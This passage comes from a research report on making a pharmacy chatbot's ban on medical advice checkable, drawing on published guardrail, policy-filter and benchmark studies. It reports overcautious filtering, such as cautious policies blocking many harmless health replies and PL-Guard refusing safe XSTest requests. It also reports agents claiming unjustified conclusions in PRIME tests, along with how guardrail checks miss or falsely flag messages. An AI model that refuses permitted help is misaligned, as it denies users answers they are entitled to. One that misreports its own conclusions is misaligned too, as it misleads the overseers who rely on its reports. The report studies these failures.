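The obvious policy is to block whatever is unknown, and this works fairly well when A is unknown. It blocks the kidney, measles and tablets messages, which V forbids anyway, and wrongly blocks only the stop-tonight message. Blocking that message could still hurt a patient who needs to stop a tablet tonight, so the pharmacy should pass it to a person who can ring the doctor.

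When E is unknown, blocking everything withholds the ambulance message from a man who may be having a heart attack, while sending everything lets through three forbidden messages. A better option is to block the reply and instead send a fixed text, written by doctors, that lists the main emergencies and tells people with those symptoms to call an ambulance. Lyu and colleagues' system also replaces blocked replies with fallback messages, although the clinicians had not yet approved the wording.

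Their paper also shows how much caution can increase the number of blocked replies. When the model could not determine a fact, the system assumed the more cautious value, for example that a possible crisis signal was real. In a test on 500 prompts from a benchmark of health questions that sound risky but that most safety filters consider harmless, the system blocked 80 replies. It would have blocked 24 if it had treated unknown facts as not triggering any rule. Sending every conversation with an unknown fact to a human reviewer would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500. After seeing these results, the two trainees decided to keep the cautious policy.

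Many of those blocks came from the wording of the questions. An earlier version of the system blocked only 30 of the same 500 replies. The team then revised the rules and reworded the questions for the model, defining acute distress more narrowly. The model now left acute distress undetermined in 56 conversations, and the system blocked all 56. When the team applied the new rules to the model's old answers, only one outcome changed. A rule-writer who rewords a component should therefore measure how often the answer becomes "unknown", even if the formula stays the same.

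### Clinical trials as a second example

*SatIR* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from a Stanford-led group, automates much of the preparatory work for a different kind of rule, the entry requirements for clinical trials. Trials publish these requirements in ordinary prose, and patients or their doctors have to work out which trials would accept the patient. *SatIR* uses language models to turn the requirements and the patient's notes into logic that a database can compare.

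An invented requirement illustrates the steps. Suppose that a trial excludes people with "type 1 or uncontrolled type 2 diabetes, unless on stable insulin".

SatIR first turns exclusions into positive requirements, so that every item is something that must be true of the patient. It then writes out shortened phrases, so that "type 1" becomes "type 1 diabetes". Next it makes the logic explicit by deciding whether "unless on stable insulin" applies to both types of diabetes or only to type 2. If it applies to both, SatIR can split the sentence into two independent requirements. The patient must either not have type 1 diabetes or be on stable insulin, and must either not have uncontrolled type 2 diabetes or be on stable insulin.

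The fifth step sorts the requirements by what should happen if the patient's notes do not mention them. Some need explicit support in the notes. Others can go unmentioned, and rule the trial out only if the notes contradict them. A third group imposes no real condition.

*Constraint Semantic Parsing*, a page on SatIR's website, gives accuracy figures for each step. In one test, the system correctly extracted all 104 requirements. When it wrote out phrases and made logic explicit, everything it produced was right, but it missed about 5% of what it should have produced. In the splitting step, 98% of its output was right and it missed 7.5%. It correctly classified how to handle missing information for about 92% of requirements. If a check finds that a step has changed the meaning, the system tries again, and if that fails, it returns to a less processed version of the text.

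The pharmacy could use the same fallback. If nobody can turn "appropriate involvement by a professional" into a component without distorting it, the pharmacy can leave the phrase as it is and send it to an expert. Zhou and colleagues similarly keep "adequate social support for follow-up", which has no entry in the medical vocabulary they use, as a variable with a plain-English description.

The database search has to leave such variables out, so SatIR drops any clause that it cannot translate safely. This broadens the search, which the designers want because a language model can later compare the full texts and remove trials that do not fit. Dropping a whole clause from V would broaden the ban, so it would block more messages. Without "not E", for instance, it would block the ambulance message. Dropping D from inside the brackets would narrow the ban and let the measles message through. The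 pharmacy therefore has to look at where a component stands in the formula before it can treat leaving out what it cannot check as cautious.

SatIR's treatment of missing information is also hard to transfer. It assumes that a patient's notes would mention any important fact. Notes that list only "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, because a doctor might leave out "acute", but they can't match a trial for ruptured suppurative appendicitis, because a doctor would almost certainly have written that down. This assumption is reasonable for a doctor's notes but much weaker for a pharmacy chat, where a customer may not think to mention her kidney disease.

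### Two published versions of the ban

Researchers have published at least two definitions of forbidden medical advice that are precise enough to compare with V, including one by Vedadi and colleagues. They count a message as individualised medical advice if it gives the patient a specific diagnosis, fitted to their situation and based on their symptoms, history or test results, or if it suggests how to manage the condition in a way fitted to their needs. Management includes medicines, tests, referrals and lifestyle changes. In the pharmacy's notation, this definition is "I and (D or R)".

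The definition makes no exception for emergencies and does not include authorisation, which is a separate stage of the process. g-AMIE interviews the patient without giving advice, while a separate guardrail model checks each reply and rewrites it if necessary, up to three times. g-AMIE then drafts a case summary and a message to the patient. A physician reviews both, makes any edits, and either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

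*PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training filters on an organisation's written policies. Its sample policy on medical advice forbids the chatbot to diagnose conditions, prescribe treatments or interpret medical data. The chatbot must always provide appropriate disclaimers and encourage users to consult a qualified professional about anything beyond general health information. A message breaks the policy if it does any of the forbidden things or omits either of the required ones. The same rules apply whether or not the message is personal, a clinician has authorised it or there is an emergency.

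Neither team tested the pharmacy's six messages, but a literal reading of their definitions gives these results:

| Message | V | g-AMIE's definition and process | PAM's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ibuprofen | permitted | permitted | forbidden (no disclaimer) |
| 2. Kidney disease | forbidden | held for a physician | forbidden |
| 3. Measles | forbidden | held for a physician | forbidden |
| 4. Ambulance | permitted | held for a physician | forbidden (no disclaimer) |
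| 5. 500 mg tablets | forbidden | held for a physician | forbidden |
| 6. Stop tonight | permitted | permitted once a physician authorises it | forbidden |

Under all three, a chatbot should not send the kidney, measles or tablets messages on its own. They differ most seriously on the ambulance message. Under g-AMIE's definition, it is a recommendation fitted to the man with chest pain, so it would have to wait for a physician who may not look at the case until later. A sensible guardrail model might well let it through anyway, but the definition provides no basis for doing so. In interviews after the g-AMIE study, some of the participating physicians asked for more ways to act on a case, including emergency referrals such as calling an ambulance.

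PAM's policy leaves out authorisation, so it forbids the stop-tonight message even if a doctor wrote every word. The two systems probably differ because they were designed for different settings. Every g-AMIE consultation ends with a physician, so the designers could leave all advice to that person. PAM's filter is meant for chatbots in general, many of which have no clinician behind them. For those, a disclaimer and a referral may be the most a policy can demand.

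The verdict on the ibuprofen message depends on which version of PAM's policy the reader uses. The full list always requires disclaimers. A one-sentence summary in the same paper requires disclaimers and referrals "on inquiries that go beyond general health and wellness information", and that condition seems to cover both requirements. On that reading, the ibuprofen message needs no disclaimer. SatIR's third step is meant to remove this kind of ambiguity.

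PAM's policy also has a component that V lacks, a ban on interpreting medical data. Suppose a customer types in a blood test and the chatbot replies, "Your potassium of 6.1 is above the normal range." PAM's policy forbids this reply. The reply is personal, but it arguably neither names a condition nor recommends anything, so V permits it, and g-AMIE's definition probably does too. A potassium level that high can be dangerous, so the pharmacy might add a component for test results, or it might decide that the customer is better off knowing.

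Both teams use five-point scales, but g-AMIE's mostly measures how sure a rater is that individualised advice was given, from "definitely not" to "definitely", while PAM's measures how serious the breach is, from severe violation at 1 to full compliance at 5. Each PAM level combines several criteria. Level 1 covers messages that prescribe a dose, and also lists "No disclaimer is provided." The tablets message gives a dose after a vague disclaimer, so it matches level 1 on the dose and level 2 on the disclaimer. The ibuprofen message fits even less well, because its content belongs at level 5 and its missing disclaimer at level 1.

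PAM scores each of its 17 sample policies separately, so a company gets one score for medical advice and another for, say, suitability for children. Within medical advice, though, a score of 2 doesn't show whether the chatbot hinted at a diagnosis or failed to refer the user to a doctor. V gives less information about severity but shows which component caused the result. Lyu and colleagues consider this the main benefit of their own design, since developers can correct a wrong fact and clinicians can correct a wrong rule. They note that nobody has tested whether such records help an independent auditor find errors.

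### What no component covers

The last step is to write down what the formula leaves out, so that nobody mistakes "V permits this message" for "this message is safe". Lyu and colleagues do this for their four rules. A reply that passes all four may still not be good care. Their list of crisis resources works only for the United States, and the system checks one exchange at a time.

The pharmacy's record would include at least these gaps:

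- **False general information.** "Ibuprofen is safe for everyone" is wrong and dangerous, but it is not about the user.
- **Posing as a doctor.** A chatbot that claims a medical licence but gives no diagnosis or recommendation passes V.
- **Test results.** V permits the potassium message unless the pharmacy adds a component for it.
- **Silence.** V never requires the chatbot to say anything, so a chatbot that ignores chest pain does not violate it.
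- **Advice spread over several messages.**

For each gap, the pharmacy can add a component, write a separate rule or accept the risk, and someone should sign the decision. Posing as a doctor probably deserves its own rule, since the pharmacy would never want it. Silence about chest pain needs a requirement like the crisis rule, because a ban can only stop messages, not require them.

Advice spread over several messages is the hardest gap to close. Suppose a customer awaiting surgery sends a photograph of her tablets, and the chatbot replies, "Those are warfarin." It then adds, "People usually stop warfarin about five days before surgery." V permits both messages, because the first is about her but contains no diagnosis or recommendation, and the second is general information. The customer then stops taking her tablets without asking anyone. The pharmacy could follow ESMA and define I and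 R for the conversation as a whole, but its learned checks would then have to judge the combined meaning of all the messages.

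## Which components can software check, and how often is it wrong?

Software can check A, the clinician's authorisation, exactly by looking it up, but I, D, R and E depend on what sentences mean. Word patterns find some of the relevant messages and trained models find more, but both make mistakes. The closest published measurements are for related questions, such as whether a paragraph contains any health advice, so they only roughly indicate how well a check on V would perform.

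### Word patterns

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a diagnostic assistant for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa that runs on a laptop without an internet connection. Health workers type in symptoms, and a small language model suggests possible diagnoses and tests. The designers did not want it to give doses, because a wrong dose for a newborn is about the most harmful thing it could produce. They expected the model to answer dosing questions even if its instructions forbade it, so they put the refusal in ordinary code that screens the health worker's text before the model receives it.

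The code blocks five kinds of request: doses for children or by body weight, doses of sedatives and controlled drugs, other doses, prescriptions, and lethal doses. It blocks a message only if it finds two separate word signals, one that marks a request and one that marks a hazard. "What dose of gentamicin for a 3 kg neonate" has both. "Gave 500 mg ceftriaxone at 0600, creatinine now 180" contains a drug and a dose but no request, so it passes, whereas a filter that reacted to the dose alone would block ordinary case notes like this one.

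On 21 test inputs that the team had held back, the code correctly refused 9 and correctly passed 12. Code that missed a quarter of the requests it should refuse would still catch all nine about 8% of the time (0.75^9 ≈ 0.075). To be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 such requests in a row without a miss. The requests would also have to be worded the way health workers word them, because the word lists might not match a question like "How much gent for this baby?"

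Walusimbi and colleagues argue that a refusal in code is testable and stays the same when somebody retrains or replaces the model. That is an advantage, but their code screens questions, whereas the pharmacy's rule is about replies. If a customer asks what ibuprofen is for, the reply could still include a dose. The pharmacy could also check replies for two signals together, such as a number followed by "mg" and the word "your". This would flag the tablets message and pass the ibuprofen message. It would also pass the kidney message, which recommends a drug without giving a number, so the check covers only part of R.

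Disclaimers are easier to find because they tend to use stock phrases. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested models from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, three times each. They searched the answers for variations of phrases such as "I am an AI" and "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and also reviewed the answers by hand. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the medical questions in 2022, when GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model in the sample, and in 0.97% in 2025.

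For images, the reported share of responses with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure seems inconsistent with the results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms and 68.8% of chest X-rays, and the unweighted average of the four 2025 models is about 10%.

The percentages also depend on what counts as a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues did not count suggestions to consult a doctor, because these do not describe the model's limits. A company with a policy like PAM's, which requires both disclaimers and referrals, would need a separate pattern for each.

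Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical output, and software could easily enforce that. But V forbids the tablets message even though it has a disclaimer. If an engineer added "and not disclaimer" to the rule, the chatbot could send that message and any diagnosis that began with "I am not a doctor".

### Trained models

A learned check can recognise advice that contains no telltale words. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tested several such checks on Health Advice, a public benchmark where the task is to decide whether a sentence or paragraph contains health advice. Mazza and Levi, who work for the vendor Plurai, compared general models given the policy as a prompt with small models they had trained for the task.

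| Model | Accuracy on 200 human-labelled passages | Accuracy on 123 generated passages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained for the task | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1-nano, untrained | 80% | 91% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73% | 94% |

A language model wrote the passages in the right-hand column, though a person verified their labels, and every model scored higher on them. A pharmacy that sees an advertised accuracy of 99% should therefore ask whether a person or a language model wrote the test passages. The 89% comes from only 200 human-labelled passages, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 93%, and the trained model's lead over GPT-4.1 may be due to chance.

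Accuracy also merges misses with false alarms, so the 89% does not show how much advice would get through. And the benchmark asks about health advice in general, which is closer to R than to V. "Everyone over 65 should have a flu vaccine" would presumably count as advice there, while V permits it because it is not personal. (The guardrail in g-AMIE answers a question much closer to V.)

Mazza and Levi had no human-labelled training data, so they used a language model to write borderline passages to fit a chosen label. A second copy of the model argued for the label, and two more judged it. If both judges accepted the label within two rounds, the passage went into the training set; otherwise, the first model rewrote it. In one comparison, training on unchecked passages lowered accuracy on human-labelled examples from 85% to 58%.

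One passage explained adjuvants, the ingredients that strengthen the body's response to a flu vaccine. The first judge labelled it health advice and the second did not. In the next round the first judge switched, reasoning that advice normally tells someone what to do. Its original label would be correct if the ban covered any health topic, which is the broadest reading. The judges therefore settled on a narrower reading without anyone consulting the people who wrote the policy, and the filter would learn that reading from the training set.

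V also has exceptions, which a benchmark of single passages does not test. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a written policy and asked for the exact list of rules that the conversation broke. It has 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including specialised advice, and three policies for each. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. The middle ones add exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest have a similar structure but use invented concepts, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows.

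GPT-5.5, the best model overall, got the whole list right in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases respectively. Claude Opus 4.7 did slightly better on the simplest and hardest policies and worse on the middle ones. This scoring is strict, because one error among 16 rules makes the whole list count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model with 96.2% accuracy on each rule would get all 16 right in 54% of cases. The 35.3% also implies about 96% accuracy per rule, so the larger number of rules could explain that entire drop. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the labels, which other models voted on. Experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in a sample they reviewed.

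Where rules were independent, models often reacted to a keyword regardless of who was making the claim or whether the sentence denied it. A pharmacy's check on D could make the same mistake with "I can't tell you whether this is measles." On the middle policies, most errors involved exceptions. Models tended to apply an exception because one phrase resembled it, even though the context ruled it out. In V, that error produces a miss. For example, a check on E that reacted to the words "chest pain" would exempt "Your chest pain is only heartburn, so take an antacid."

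Zhang and colleagues also asked the models about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached. On the middle policies, this raised GPT-5.5's score from 35.3% to 51.5%, and that of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, an open model made for applying written policies, from 2.0% to 42.3%. On the simplest policies, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse this way, scoring 47.8%. These results support dividing a ban into components, at least where exceptions matter and the model is small.

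### Joining the answers by logic

Once a model has answered the narrow questions, ordinary software can apply the formula. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, built a filter that does this with probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. For each component, a language model answers "True" or "False", and the software reads the probability the model assigns to each word. If "True" gets 0.6 and "False" gets 0.2, the component's probability is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts, then combines the components' probabilities.

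In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refused. The filter estimated a probability of 0.867 that the reply was a refusal and 0.621 that the context was harmless. A needless refusal requires both, so ProbLog multiplied them and got about 0.54. This exceeded the 0.5 threshold, so the filter had the chatbot answer the question.

Chatterji and colleagues compared four set-ups on XSTest, a benchmark with 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones that often sound unsafe. All four used the same Phi-3 model, and a different model graded the replies.

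| Set-up | Unsafe requests that got harmful help | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy placed in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| A model judges the reply against the whole policy | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard let through one harmful reply in 200, compared with 12 for the model that judged the whole policy, but it refused 36 safe requests instead of 13. That may be a good trade for weapons or fraud, while a pharmacy whose customers mostly ask harmless questions might prefer the whole-policy model. Going from 4 components to 16 cut the share of unsafe requests that got harmful help from 2.0% to 0.5%, and going to 24 brought no further improvement.

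In one mistake, the filter allowed a reply to a request for another person's official record. The model gave a probability of 0.060 to "the request is harmful" and 0.107 to "the reply gives harmful instructions". ProbLog correctly multiplied these to get 0.006, so the filter let the reply through. The recorded probabilities made it easy to see that the error was in the model's estimates, not in the logic. Chatterji and colleagues propose new components for this case, such as whether the user is authorised to see the record. They add that the benchmark's label is debatable, since the reply only directed the user to the proper government office.

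Multiplying probabilities can let a message pass a rule like V even when the model rates each component as more likely true than false. If the model gives 0.7 to I and 0.7 to R, the product is 0.49, so the message passes. The more components a rule joins with "and", the lower the product falls. The pharmacy could lower the threshold for longer rules, or turn each answer into a yes or no before combining them. It would have to test either choice on real messages, because the model's 0.7 does not necessarily mean that it is right 70% of the time.

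*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) keeps yes-or-no answers but restricts what an AI agent may conclude from them. The agent reviews a record, such as a report of a software flaw, and decides how far it meets an organisation's requirements. Before the review starts, the system fixes which combinations of checks would justify each conclusion. Separate software then records the result of every check and rejects any conclusion the results do not justify. When the checks were exact tests of data fields, an agent that could see the requirements but was free to ignore them reported unjustified conclusions in 26.7% of 480 tasks. PRIME reported none, but the test guaranteed this because its scoring used the same rules and field values as PRIME.

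For 240 other tasks, Khosravi and Huo replaced some of the field tests with a language model's reading of a text. The model has to record its answer with a quotation. They call this record an attestation, although no identified person is responsible for it. A reviewer can look at the quotation, and an exact check can confirm that its words occur in the text. The check can't confirm that the words support the answer, since "it is measles" also occurs in "I doubt that it is measles."

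PRIME now authorised a false conclusion in 4.6% of tasks, about the same as the 4.2% for the agent that was free to ignore the requirements. This is partly because PRIME prompts the agent to run further checks, and each extra reading is another chance to be wrong. Without the prompts, the rate was 1.7%. When the system accepted a reading only if a second reading agreed, false conclusions fell from 4.6% to 0.8%, or from 11 tasks to 2. The second reading required 1.2 extra model calls per task, and the average score for correct conclusions dropped from 57.5 to 55.1 out of 100.

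### What error rates mean for a million messages

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot drafts 1,000,000 messages and V forbids 2% of them. A check catches 95% of the forbidden messages and wrongly stops 2% of the rest.

| | Stopped | Sent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 19,000 | 1,000 (misses) | 20,000 |
| Permitted | 19,600 (false alarms) | 960,400 | 980,000 |

Slightly more than half of the stopped messages are false alarms, because permitted messages are much more common than prohibited ones. Pharmacists would need about 640 hours to review all 38,600 stopped messages at a minute each. They would release the false alarms but would not find the 1,000 prohibited messages that the check missed, which customers have already received.

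The check classifies about 97.9% of messages correctly. A check that never stopped anything would get about 98% right, so overall accuracy doesn't show how well the check works, and the pharmacy has to measure misses and false alarms separately. Misses are harder to measure because a random sample of 1,000 messages contains only about 20 forbidden ones, and doctors may disagree about which 20 they are. The pharmacy would need a much larger sample or a deliberately collected set of forbidden messages.

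V needs several answers per message, and the errors combine differently under "and" and "or". This example uses two checks, each with the error rates above. For simplicity, it assumes that every forbidden message has both components and every permitted message has neither.

| How the rule uses the two checks | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Stops a message if both say yes, errors independent | 1,950 | 392 |
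| Stops a message if either says yes, errors independent | 50 | 38,808 |
| Either rule, if both checks always err on the same messages | 1,000 | 19,600 |

When a rule joins two components with "and", as in "I and R", both checks have to catch a forbidden message. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, so the miss rate nearly doubles, from 5% to 9.75%. A false alarm requires two mistakes at once, which happens for 0.04% of permitted messages. When a rule uses "or", as in "D or R", a miss requires two mistakes and a false alarm requires only one. If the two checks always fail on the same messages, adding the second check changes nothing.

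The estimate of 392 false alarms is too low, because many permitted messages do have one of the components. For example, "Your prescription is ready" is about the customer's own circumstances, so the check on I correctly detects that component, and an error in the check on R is enough to cause a false alarm. If half of the permitted messages are like this, the number of false alarms rises to about 9,500.

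Exceptions work in the opposite direction. If a check on E wrongly reports an emergency for 2% of the 19,000 forbidden messages that the original check stopped, the chatbot sends another 380 of them.

The assumption that errors are independent is probably false when the same model answers every question. A customer's slang or a misleading phrase can cause the model to misjudge both I and R. Khosravi and Huo's figures suggest how much errors overlap. Of the single readings that PRIME accepted, 10.1% were wrong. If a second reading erred independently at the same rate, only about 1.2% of the answers on which both agreed would be wrong. The actual share was 2.7%, though that is only 6 of 222 answers. A pharmacy can measure this overlap by running all its checks on the same labelled messages and counting how often they fail together.

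### Checks generated from a policy document

Writing checks by hand is slow, so several groups have had language models write them from the policy itself. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, do this for AI agents that use tools, such as a customer-service agent that can change a flight booking. Their software converts a written policy into rules that allow or block each tool call. It works in four passes:

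1. PARSE splits the policy into clauses.
2. EXTRACT has a language model turn each clause into candidate rules, using conditions from a fixed list. It runs five times, and a rule needs a majority of the runs to survive.
3. RESOLVE tests every candidate for structural defects, using the published descriptions of the tools and two lookup tables that people prepared. It uses no language model.
4. MATERIALIZE writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

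RESOLVE found defects in 29 of 79 candidate rules from an airline's policy (37%) and 7 of 53 from a retailer's (13%), and repaired or rejected them. One retail clause required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never have used any of them. Another rule would have required a customer's approval just to look up a flight's status. In a separate trial without the third pass, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work at all.

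Yu and colleagues measured violations with rules they had written by hand, to avoid grading the generated rules against themselves. Among tool calls that changed something, such as a booking, the share that broke policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Part of the airline result comes from the agent making fewer such calls (116 instead of 353), but it also completed somewhat more of its tasks.

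The starting figures depend heavily on how one reads a clause about customer confirmation. Yu and colleagues required a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" can cover a whole batch of announced changes, the airline figures become 36.8% before and 2.6% after, and the retail figures become 13.6% before and 5.3% after. The handwritten rules cover only 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses, so a low violation rate does not mean the agent followed the whole policy. More than half of the remaining retail violations involved two clauses for which the software had generated no rule.

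A rule can pass every structural test and still mean the wrong thing. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The software produced a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send them. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations. In those where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests.

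Comparing the generated rules with the handwritten ones missed a subtler error. The airline forbids changes to the flights on a basic-economy booking but lets customers upgrade the cabin. Both the generated rule and the handwritten one wrongly blocked upgrades, so the comparison showed no difference. The team found the mistake only by having another language model review the refusals against the full policy and then checking its objections.

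NOMOS would do little for "no medical advice" directly, because it governs tool calls, and Yu and colleagues explicitly exclude policies about what an agent may say. Software can compare a tool call's named fields, such as a booking number, with a record, but a sentence about a rash has no field for "diagnosis". If the pharmacy made "send a doctor's instruction" a separate tool, a gate like NOMOS could enforce A by refusing to run the tool without a matching authorisation, but it could not detect a recommendation in an ordinary chat message.

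Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, go further in proving that generated checks are correct. In one version of their system, a language model first rewrites the policy as a formal specification in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It then writes the checking code, together with proofs that each check always agrees with its rule in the specification. No proof covers the rewriting of the policy, so a person still has to compare the specification with the policy's ordinary wording, but they can read the specification instead of all the code.

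On a set of telecom support tasks, a Qwen3 model scored 32% by itself, 84% with the proved checks, and 88% with Python checks that people had validated by hand. The proofs therefore replaced much of the manual work with a small drop in score. But most of the improvement depended on information that was not in the policy, and Python checks based on the policy alone reached only 42%. For instance, the policy allowed agents to add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, while the tasks required exactly 2 GB. The team discovered this difference by studying failed attempts, and a proof that the code matched the policy would not have revealed it.

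The software also has to read the facts correctly before it can apply a proved check. Bhat and colleagues found no reading errors in about 14,600 tool calls in which the facts were already in named fields. The pharmacy would have no such fields for I, D and R, so this result would not carry over to its chatbot.

When a policy was vague, the generated checks were too cautious. On a benchmark of agent safety, one policy item warned against calling tools "before obtaining the necessary information", without defining what was necessary. The checks raised the safety score from 49% to 58% but made the agent less helpful on tasks that it could have completed safely. A check generated from OpenAI's "appropriate involvement" clause would likewise rest on a guess about what "appropriate" means, and a cautious guess could block messages that a professional had already reviewed.

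## What do experts attest, and how far do they agree?

Someone has to decide what a word like "appropriate" means before software can check it, and the pharmacy will want an expert to sign for that decision. "A doctor approved it" is too vague a record, because an expert may be vouching for the definition of a component, the labels on example messages, one message to one patient, the error rates of a new release, or the list of exceptions. These require different evidence and often experts from different professions.

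### Five things an expert can vouch for

| What the expert vouches for | Evidence the expert needs | Who is competent |
|---|---|---|
| The definition is sound | The ban's purpose, the wording of each component, borderline examples | The ban's authors or a lawyer for the intent; a GP or pharmacist for the medical terms |
| The example messages have the right labels | The written definition and the whole conversation | Clinicians who have practised with the definition |
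| This message may go to this patient | The patient's records and the exact text | The prescriber, or a clinician who treats the condition |
| The error rates are acceptable for this release | Misses and false alarms on labelled messages, with margins of error | A statistician, a clinician and a manager |
| The list of exceptions is complete | Triage protocols, past incidents, a log of blocked messages | Emergency doctors, with advice on children, pregnancy and poisoning |

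A doctor who attests to the definition of R agrees that "recommends an intervention" captures the purpose of the ban. A doctor who labels messages must apply that definition even when she thinks a recommendation is excellent. Doctors can't tell from their medical training what the ban was meant to cover. A cardiologist knows whether a blood pressure log helps patients, but only the pharmacy's managers know whether they wanted to stop the chatbot from suggesting one.

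A clinician who has labelled a hundred messages like the stop-tonight one still can't approve it without the patient's records.

Assessing an error rate takes more than one kind of expertise. For the check that missed 1,000 forbidden messages in a million, a statistician can confirm the estimate, and a clinician can judge how many of those messages could hurt someone. A manager with the authority to delay the release should decide whether to accept that risk, and sign for the decision.

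Completeness is the hardest claim to support because it concerns emergencies nobody on the team has thought of. A doctor can honestly attest only that specific people searched specific sources by a given date and found nothing to add.

### Agreement beyond chance

An expert's signature is weak evidence if a second expert would have labelled the messages differently. Suppose two doctors each label the same 100 messages. They agree that 40 are advice and that 40 are not. They disagree on the other 20, with each doctor calling 10 of them advice. Their raw agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.8.

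Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Each doctor called 50 messages advice, and two people who did that at random would agree on half of the messages (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the doctors filled:

> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction for chance matters most when one answer is rare, as forbidden messages are in ordinary traffic. If both doctors call 5 messages advice and 85 not advice, and each calls 5 of the other 10 advice when the other doctor does not, their raw agreement rises to 0.9. But chance agreement is now 0.82, so kappa falls to 0.44. The doctors agreed on only 5 of the 15 messages that at least one of them called advice.

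Kappa does not show who is right. Two doctors who learned the same mistaken definition could score 1.

### How far physicians agree about chatbot replies

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a benchmark of health conversations in which a language model grades replies against criteria written by physicians. To test the model's grading, OpenAI also asked physicians whether replies met 34 of the criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which were judged by just two physicians. They answered "met" 77% of the time, so chance alone would produce about 65% agreement. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore a little under 0.4.

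The model grader, GPT-4.1, did about as well as a physician. Its macro F1 was 0.709. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives the rarer verdict, "not met", as much weight as "met". Physicians compared with each other scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. The result seems reliable, since *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on 3,000 cases and GPT-4.1 scored 0.707. In *MeditronFO* (2026), the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 0.698, against 0.672 for the physicians.

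Two graders that agree with physicians about equally well can still give different scores. With Gemma-4-31B as grader, one OpenAI model scored 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark than OpenAI had reported with GPT-4.1, but 6.4 points lower on the part that uses the shared criteria. Anyone who attests to the pharmacy's error rates should therefore record which model or person did the grading.

Physicians disagreed more often about emergency referrals (25.8% of cases) than about hedging, or how a reply expresses uncertainty (19.2%). The pharmacy's emergency exception depends on the same kind of judgement, so experts may disagree about when it applies.

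OpenAI published a successor, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), one physician wrote each conversation and its criteria, another reviewed them, and a final stage resolved any remaining ambiguity. At least three physicians handled each of the 525 tasks. It is presumably hard to give every label that much attention. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies for the company by June.

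In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. Pairs of physicians judged whether replies met the criteria and agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements, with a kappa of 0.51. The best model grader reached a kappa of 0.70, but it was compared with final labels, from which the team had already removed the disagreements between individual physicians.

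The same pairs also reviewed the criteria and gave matching ratings 93.7% of the time, but almost all of those matches were approvals. At least one reviewer flagged 65 of the 1,020 criteria, and the two reviewers gave the same rating to only about one of those 65. One doctor's "no issue" is therefore weak evidence that a definition is sound, because a second doctor may well object to it.

Hisada and colleagues also give a good reason to choose attesters who know the users' country. One HealthBench case about chest pain came from Brazil, and its translated criteria required a reply to give Brazilian emergency numbers. A Brazilian emergency doctor could have attested to those criteria in good faith, but none of 54 replies written for Japanese users met that requirement. After physicians changed the number to Japan's 119, 48 of the 54 met it.

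### Harm from saying too little

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked physicians to judge harm instead of compliance with a rule. They based 100 cases on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Across these cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood count or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing each other's ratings.

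Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9. A 1 meant taking the action could cause severe harm, a 9 meant omitting it could, and 4 to 6 meant the balance was uncertain. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe; otherwise the team lowered its severity by one level. For 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, the three ratings were within two points of each other. This is a looser standard than agreement on a yes-or-no label, since 7, 8 and 9 count as agreement even though they mean mild, moderate and severe harm.

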